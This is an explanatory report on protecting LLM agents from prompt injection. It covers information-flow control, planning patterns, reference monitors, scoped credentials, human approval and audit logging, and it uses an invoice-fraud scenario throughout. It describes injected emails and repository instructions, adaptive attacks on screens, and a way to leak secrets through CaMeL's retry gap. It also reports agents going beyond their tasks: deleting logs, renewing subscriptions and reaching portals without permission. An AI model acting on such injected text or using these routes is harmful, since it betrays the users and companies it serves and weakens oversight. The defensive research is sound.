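Better screening can help, as scanning tool results did in Anthropic's coding test. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested an enterprise screening tool on Claude Code and Codex, but it reacted in only one of nine tests meant to trigger it, and neither agent's score improved. The tool also flagged a skill scanner as a prompt injection, which broke the scanner's workflow, so Gore turned the tool off except when testing it. Other products may do better, but the conflict shows that a company should test its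 safeguards together.

Screens and marking may also fail once attackers adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which attack success against such defences rose from near zero to over 90%. In the paper's own small, preliminary test of a defence that enforces rules outside the model, the rate went from 4.2% to 2.6% under an adaptive attack. The experiments and attackers differed, so these results don't show how large the gap between the two kinds of defence is. A gap is plausible, however, because an attacker can reword a message until a screen passes it, but rewording doesn't change what a fixed rule allows.

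A screen for instructions would also miss an email from the thief that contained only a new account number. To stop that payment, the software has to track where the number came from.

### Information-flow control

In information-flow control, software outside the model attaches a provenance label to every value. It works out the label of each new value from the labels of its inputs, and checks the labels before an action. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two marks in their examples, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can carry neither, either or both. When a program combines two values, the result carries the marks of both:

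L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

The result therefore has the trust level of its least trusted input and the secrecy level of its most secret input. Information-flow control applies this rule while the agent works, and the skill scanner SCS applies a similar rule to skills before anyone uses them.

Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool refuses any payee account that carries U. The bookkeeper's requests and the supplier records the bookkeeper entered don't carry it, but every supplier's email does. When the thief emails a new account number in the Danish supplier's name, the number gets the U mark and keeps it if the agent copies or reformats the number. If the agent then tries to schedule a payment to that account, the tool refuses, however convincing the email was.

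The rule also has to cover changes to supplier records. Otherwise the agent could save the thief's account number in the ledger and later read it back as trusted data. The rule would also block an update from an honest supplier who had changed banks, so the bookkeeper would have to confirm the new number, perhaps by phone, and enter it by hand.

The union rule can also block payment of a genuine invoice. Suppose the agent takes the supplier's name from the email and looks up the account number in the ledger. The ledger is trusted, but the email determined which record the agent read, so the account number carries U and the software blocks the payment.

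The usual solution is an endorsement, an explicit step that relabels an untrusted value as trusted for a particular purpose. The company could endorse the choice of supplier if it is one of, say, 40 approved suppliers. A malicious email could still lead the agent to pay the wrong one of the 40, which is at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of influence, but it couldn't introduce a new account. Garby and colleagues use the same method to let an agent put a category it read from an email into the subject line of its reply.

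The S mark protects private data in a similar way. If the ledger is marked S and the mail tool blocks data marked S from going to outside addresses, an injected instruction can't make the agent email the ledger to a stranger. The agent also can't tell a supplier when to expect payment, unless the company makes an exception, called declassification, to release that date.

All of this depends on correct labels, and tool replies are hard to label. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, two leading systems, CaMeL and FIDES, label a reply mainly by which tool sent it and what the current call contained. But a local MCP server often runs for a whole session and receives the data from every call. If it kept private figures from one call and returned them in its reply to a later, harmless one, the figures could get a label that is too permissive.

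### How one document can taint everything

A conventional program keeps its values in separate variables, so software can track each one. A model reads its whole context at once, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts shaped a given output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of everything in the context.

Everything the invoice agent writes after opening the first email therefore carries U. It couldn't even pay the office rent, although the bookkeeper had requested the payment and supplied the account number. Labels stop being useful once every value carries all of them, a problem the paper calls label explosion.

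Researchers are trying to measure influence more precisely, for example by removing one input and checking whether the agent's action changes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which uses the records of a finished run to work out which sources influenced which actions. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real connections, and 92.1% of the connections it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark themselves, around the kinds of influence it was designed to find. NeuroTaint could help a company investigate a wrong payment, but it can't prevent one because it runs afterwards.

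### Planning before reading

An agent can avoid much of the problem by deciding what to do before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. David C quotes a simpler version of this principle, in which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. For example, a model reading a supplier's email may not schedule payments, because suppliers may not schedule them.

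Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such an agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
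| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then handles the outside data | Change the data that the program handles |
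| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through text that remains |

In one example, an agent finds this month's invoices among a set of files and emails them to the accounts department. If a single model read all the files, instructions in one malicious file could make it send other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice.

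CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with information-flow control. For the bookkeeper's request, the planning model would write a short program that fetches the emails, has the second model extract the supplier and amount from each, looks up the supplier's account and schedules the payment. An interpreter runs the program and tracks each variable's label. Because the values stay separate, an email taints only what the program computes from it, so the agent can still pay the rent.

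Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents work with and without injected instructions. Each system attempted every task three times without an attack. The researchers then combined each task with nine attacks, although some of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
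|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 (MiMo-v2.5 only) |

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks reduced the number of tasks it completed by nearly half. The margins of error are wide because there are only 16 different tasks, but TypeGuard, another recent system, shows the same pattern. With its policies on, it completed 8 of AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the messaging service Slack, down from 15.

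Even without its checks, CaMeL separates planning from reading. That separation seems to have stopped most of the attacks on these tasks, with the checks stopping the last 1% or so. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. An attacker who studied the agent's likely plans might choose more useful targets than the benchmark's attacks do.

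### Newer systems

Randori improves on CaMeL partly in how it handles failed programs. When a program fails, the agent has to rewrite it, but the error message may contain outside text that would taint the new plan. CaMeL retries in a part of the software that doesn't track labels. Garby and colleagues show that an attacker could use this gap to learn a secret one bit at a time by observing whether the policy blocked each attempt. Randori tests its program on a simulated bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real one.

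CaMeL can also miss information that a program reveals through a step it skips. Suppose a variable changes only if the company's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, although anyone who sees that value can tell that the balance is high.

Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that secret data can't affect public output, except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers any program that Randori's model might write. It assumes that the developers labelled every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. It doesn't ensure that the model endorses only values that should be trusted.

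Randori relies on endorsement for some of its usefulness, and both successful attacks exploited endorsement. Both occurred in the same task, where the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The user has told the agent to take the payee from the file, and no label can show whether the bill is genuine. CaMeL's developers do not count this among the attacks their system is meant to stop.

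PACE, the system from Li and colleagues, checks each tool call just before it runs. It looks for links between the call and the protected or untrusted values the agent has encountered, rather than tracking labels through the model, and checks whether the user's request permits the call's effects. On eight benchmarks, it completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Across 79 comparisons of attack success, it had the lowest rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14.

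That drawback is much smaller than CaMeL's, but PACE also provides much less assurance. The version Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that the provenance check has blocked, so their full guarantee applies only to a stricter version that they didn't test. PACE can also fail to recognise private data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. Most of its security gain came from checking what each call would do rather than where its contents came from.

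Information-flow control has also reached commercial software. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES is now part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and updates the labels automatically as content passes through tools.

### Keeping labels out of the agent's reach

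A label is of little use if the agent can change it. Suppose the mail server returned each message with a field marked "untrusted", and the agent had to copy that field into its later calls. The agent might leave it out by mistake, or an injected instruction might get the agent to write "trusted" instead.

*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that such information should travel "out of band", through infrastructure that the agent can neither read nor write. The paper also argues that fixed configuration should determine how that infrastructure behaves, and that the information should be preserved as work passes between systems and agents.

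They work for Redpanda, which makes a platform of this kind, and demonstrate it with agents that manage investments for several clients. An agent requests holdings without naming a client, and a gateway identifies the agent by its credential and adds the right client to the request. Even a misled agent can't request another client's holdings, because the tool gives it no way to name one.

The design assumes that the platform is secure and that its administrators have written the right policies, and it can still depend on information from the agent. In the demonstration, trades above a set value need human approval, and Akidau and colleagues say a compromised agent can't avoid this by misreporting the value. But by their own description, the agent supplies the estimate that the platform compares with the limit. The claim would hold only if the platform calculated the value itself.

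Keeping labels out of the agent's reach doesn't solve the mixing problem either. A gateway can record that the invoice agent has read a supplier's email, but not whether the email influenced a particular payment.

### Trust lost between turns

Many harnesses rely on the model to track who each piece of text came from, which can go wrong over a longer conversation. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of models and harnesses on 128 cases. In each case, the agent's owner sends three messages about a legitimate task, and a file or other item that the agent handles during the task contains a malicious instruction.

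Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. Attacks on the same model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw but only 12.6% in Nanobot, another open-source harness. Bai and colleagues suggest the gap may come from how each harness shows the model where text came from and what the owner has authorised, but their experiment can't isolate the cause.

In Nanobot, attacks on the agent's memory and other stored information often succeeded when a later message from the owner led the agent to trust suspicious content. The bookkeeper might tell the invoice agent to "use the updated details", meaning a new delivery address, and the agent might take this as approval for the thief's bank account. If the harness stored the account number's label outside the model, the number would still be labeled U after that message, and the harness could ask the bookkeeper to confirm that specific number.

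Identifying a risk wasn't enough to prevent harm. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw explicitly identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. Bai and colleagues recommend that the harness keep a record of where content came from throughout a conversation and itself block unsafe actions, but they didn't test such a harness.

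## Controls on what an agent can do

Even if a harmful email influences an agent, the company can often prevent the damage by checking each action before it takes effect. The same check can catch the agent's own mistakes, such as the unrequested subscription renewal, because it evaluates the action regardless of what caused it.

### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before it happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a program running under an operating system. The program can request anything, but the operating system treats every request as untrusted.

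Suppose the invoice agent's model outputs a tool call to pay the Danish supplier €2,466. The reference monitor intercepts the call before it reaches the accounting service. It identifies the agent, the user and the task from credentials and records that the model can't edit. It looks up the policy for that task, which might allow payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers already in the ledger. If the call fits the policy, the monitor sends it on. If a rule forbids the call, the monitor blocks it and returns an error to the model. If the policy requires approval or doesn't cover the call, the monitor refers it to the bookkeeper.

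*Trident* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind. In its example, an agent looks up a caterer in the company's vendor records, and the monitor then allows one payment to the account listed there. A successful payment uses up the permission, so the agent can't pay twice. If an injected instruction leads the agent to try paying a different account, taken from an email, the monitor blocks the payment because the account didn't come from a vendor record.

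A monitor reliably protects a resource only if every route from the agent to that resource passes through the monitor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no direct internet connection, but a shared software service sent requests for them without an adequate check. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) conclude in *guardscope* that no single position gives a monitor both broad coverage and a clear view of what each action means. They derived this mostly from analysis, and they tested only four of the 15 types of route they identified.

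Controls can cover the invoice agent's actions more easily than a coding agent's because the invoice agent acts only through a few remote services. Those services can also enforce limits. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment service should enforce the payment limit.

The agent must also be unable to change the monitor or its policy, even indirectly. In *Trident*, a language model helps to set the policy when the task starts. If the agent later requests an action the policy doesn't cover, the user decides whether to allow it, but only if a more general policy permits it. The monitor doesn't get a new rule from the language model, because the agent could then shape the policy through its requests.

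A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide immediately, often without knowing what the user would have wanted. *Kairos* (2026) argues that such a monitor must err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. The paper's monitor can also hold an action and decide before it becomes final. For example, the invoice agent could prepare a batch of payments for the bookkeeper to check before any money moves. If the monitor later refuses a held payment, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the supplier had been paid. Holding is less useful when the agent needs a service's reply to take its next step.

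### Credentials for one task

Companies often give an agent one set of permissions that covers everything it might ever do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that this is often more than a given task needs, and that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

OpenAI recommends a separate token for each task, tied to the agent and the person who started the task. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one service and one kind of action. For Monday's invoices, the harness might get one credential that can read the mailbox for an hour and another that can enter bills but can't change suppliers' bank details. The thief's email could still lead the agent to request a change of bank details, but the accounting service would reject it.

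Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do if one is stolen, but a company still needs a way to cut off access before they expire. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way.

The service should check permissions on every request, not just when the agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical support agent that relies on stored permission decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and uses those old decisions to reach customer accounts.

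A company needs separate limits on which records an agent can read and where it can send data. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself, but it has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them some other way. The invoice agent might be allowed to read only the ledger entries for the supplier it is dealing with, and to send messages only to addresses in the supplier records.

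The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter proposal, under which no agent may have all three parts of the "lethal trifecta". Under this rule, the company would have to divide the invoice agent's work among several agents.

### Dropping privileges after reading untrusted text

The rule that David C quotes, under which a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges, comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the text comes from several people, the agent keeps only the permissions that they and its user all share:

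P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(author₁) ∩ … ∩ P(authorₙ)

This rule would have stopped the attack on ServiceNow, in which an administrator's agents read a ticket from an ordinary account and then copied a confidential ticket into it. The ticket's author couldn't read the confidential ticket, so the agents would have lost access to it as soon as they read the author's text, whether or not anyone recognised that text as an attack.

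Taken literally, however, the rule would stop the invoice agent from doing its job. Suppliers aren't allowed to enter bills in the company's ledger, so the agent would lose that permission when it opened its first invoice. The company could instead separate reading from acting, as in the dual LLM pattern. The model that reads the emails could be limited to returning a supplier number, an amount and a due date. A malicious email could then still supply false values, but it couldn't cause any other kind of action.

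### A coding agent and a harmful instruction

OpenAI's August 2026 guide gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a company's private code repository. The agent has permission to read the code, run company-approved tests and submit its fix as a draft pull request. However, the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test.

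If the agent follows this text, it can still try to install the package, but a policy on outside software blocks the installation. It can also try to disable the test, but the repository's rules should reject the change. The agent's credential lets it propose a fix but not merge it into the main code, so it can't put anything into production. Limits on network access help contain the attempt, and the records help the company investigate it.

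The agent may still waste time or leave a harmful change in its draft, which a reviewer then has to notice. It has also read private code, which it could disclose through any permitted connection that the network limits don't cover. OpenAI presents this as an illustration and reports no test of how well the controls work together.

This example uses fixed rules to block actions. A company could also use a second model to review each action, which might flag a suspicious change that no rule covers. But OpenAI says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The reviewing model is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

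### Human approval

When a policy can't settle a decision, the usual solution is to ask a person. Microsoft's red team found that human approval was the most consistently exploited weakness in the agent systems it tested.

People also approve most requests when there is no attack. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

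*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides better evidence, from 113 participants outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
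|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | About 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to them | 54% |
| They set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 40% |

In the second group, the model passed all seven of these actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. When the assistant asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

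These figures may overstate the problem. One of the seven actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many users might welcome that call, and 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved it. The first group blocked about 68% of the other six actions. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk. The third group's result is less certain, because Yan recruited some of its members separately and its difference from the second group wasn't statistically reliable. Even so, people who saw every action approved about a third of the more clearly unwanted ones.

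Microsoft recommends designing approval as a security control. The software should split a combined action into parts, so that the bookkeeper decides separately on a new bank account and on the payment to it. It should also write the summary in the approval request from the actual tool calls, because a misled agent might describe a change of bank account as a routine update. OpenAI adds that the request should show the action's effect and destination. The approval window in Invariant Labs' test of Cursor showed neither, so users couldn't see that they were sending out their login keys.

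Approval should be stricter for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage. Entering a draft bill might need no approval, while paying a new account might require a phone call to the supplier. A fixed rule should trigger the approval request, not the model's judgement. The company should also watch for unusually many requests, which could be an attempt to wear the user down. Microsoft's announcement gives no measurements of how much this design helps. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

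### Records of what the agent did

If the thief's email leads the agent to change the supplier's bank details, the accounting service's log shows the change but not the email. To find out why the agent acted, the company needs records from the harness and the monitor as well.

OpenAI's minimum list of what to record covers the person who started the task, the agent and task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. OpenAI also recommends connecting these to the deploying company's other security records. An investigator could then start from the changed bank account, use the task's identifier to find the tool call, and read what was in the context when the model made it. The policy record would show which rule allowed the change. These records still wouldn't prove that the email caused the action.

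Refused and failed calls are also worth recording. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so an unusual series of failed calls could reveal one before it succeeds. David C suggests that companies may need to log everything the model reads and writes, but that log would contain a lot of private information. OpenAI advises companies to redact or minimise sensitive content and keep references to it. The invoice company could record an email's identifier instead of its text, but it would lose the evidence if someone deleted the email.

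The agent must not be able to alter these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install security updates and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

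Records don't prevent harm, and they help only if someone reads them. OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal by reviewing earlier activity, about two months after the access began.

### Turning a request into a policy

The main objection to these controls is that a monitor needs an exact policy, while people give agents tasks in ordinary language. A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. The bookkeeper may ask the invoice agent for something different every day, and a task may need a permission that nobody expected. Some rules are also hard to state exactly. A monitor can't enforce "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines which data are sensitive and what counts as sharing.

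*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides policies into four classes, which the table illustrates with rules for the invoice agent.

| Class of policy | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | No payment above €5,000 | The current tool call |
| Relational | Pay only an account that came from the supplier's record | The current call and earlier steps |
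| Timed | Pay only if the bookkeeper approved the invoice within the last day | Earlier steps and when they happened |
| Content-semantic | Reveal nothing confidential in an email | A judgement about what the text means |

Formal monitors can check the first three but not the last, so the rules that would stop the thief's payment are fairly easy to enforce, while a rule against careless emails is not.

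A language model could translate the bookkeeper's request into a policy for ordinary software to enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody can yet guarantee the translation matches what the user meant. If it is wrong, the monitor will enforce the wrong policy. The paper still argues for an explicit policy because people can inspect it and tighten it predictably. If the company removes a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything the old policy forbade remains forbidden, which retraining a model cannot guarantee.

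Setting agents' permissions automatically already removes much unnecessary access, but it also interrupts legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, weighted by risk. Compared with granting every permission, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions. Adding a small language model that predicted what each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

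But the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks, and the 84.4% includes permissions it removed by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in only 11 tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42, compared with 23 for the small model. Neither model met Noyan's preset standard that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a permission they needed. Both models read the task description, so an attacker who could alter it might obtain extra permissions.

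Fixed bans on certain combinations of permissions were cruder. With the small model off, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They added no measurable protection when the small model was on.

Even simple rules can fail if the software misclassifies a tool. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their likely consequences so that a user's rules could apply to them. When a rule banned one kind of action, the software let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Errors may be rarer in ordinary use, because the test included many deliberately ambiguous tools. But Yan didn't test misleading descriptions written by an attacker.

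*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that an agent can complete more tasks when small programs check a tool's arguments and the database before an action. These checks can stop a wrong change that would make the rest of the task impossible. For example, if the invoice agent tried to mark an unpaid bill as paid, a check could refuse the change and give the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

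The burden of these controls therefore depends on how well the rules fit the task. OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work difficult, employees may turn to tools with less oversight. The Frontier Model Forum points out that permissions that expire after each use are a particular problem for recurring tasks. If the bookkeeper had to renew the agent's access every Monday, the agent would save less time, and the bookkeeper might start renewing the access without reviewing it.

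### Official guidance

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The other five agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

The agencies recommend running every request through a central policy check, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

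They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this closely might let the invoice agent prepare payments but not make them, and might hesitate to give it access to the whole ledger.

Work on technical standards is at an earlier stage. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and authorise their actions. The concept paper sets no requirements, and NIST accepted public comments on it until 2 April 2026.

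Some risks are beyond any one company's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents run by one organisation from those that meet under shared rules or on the open internet. One organisation can impose controls on all the agents only in the first case. The invoice company can check every payment its own agent requests, but if a supplier's agent wrote the email, the company can't limit that agent's permissions or inspect its logs without the supplier's agreement.
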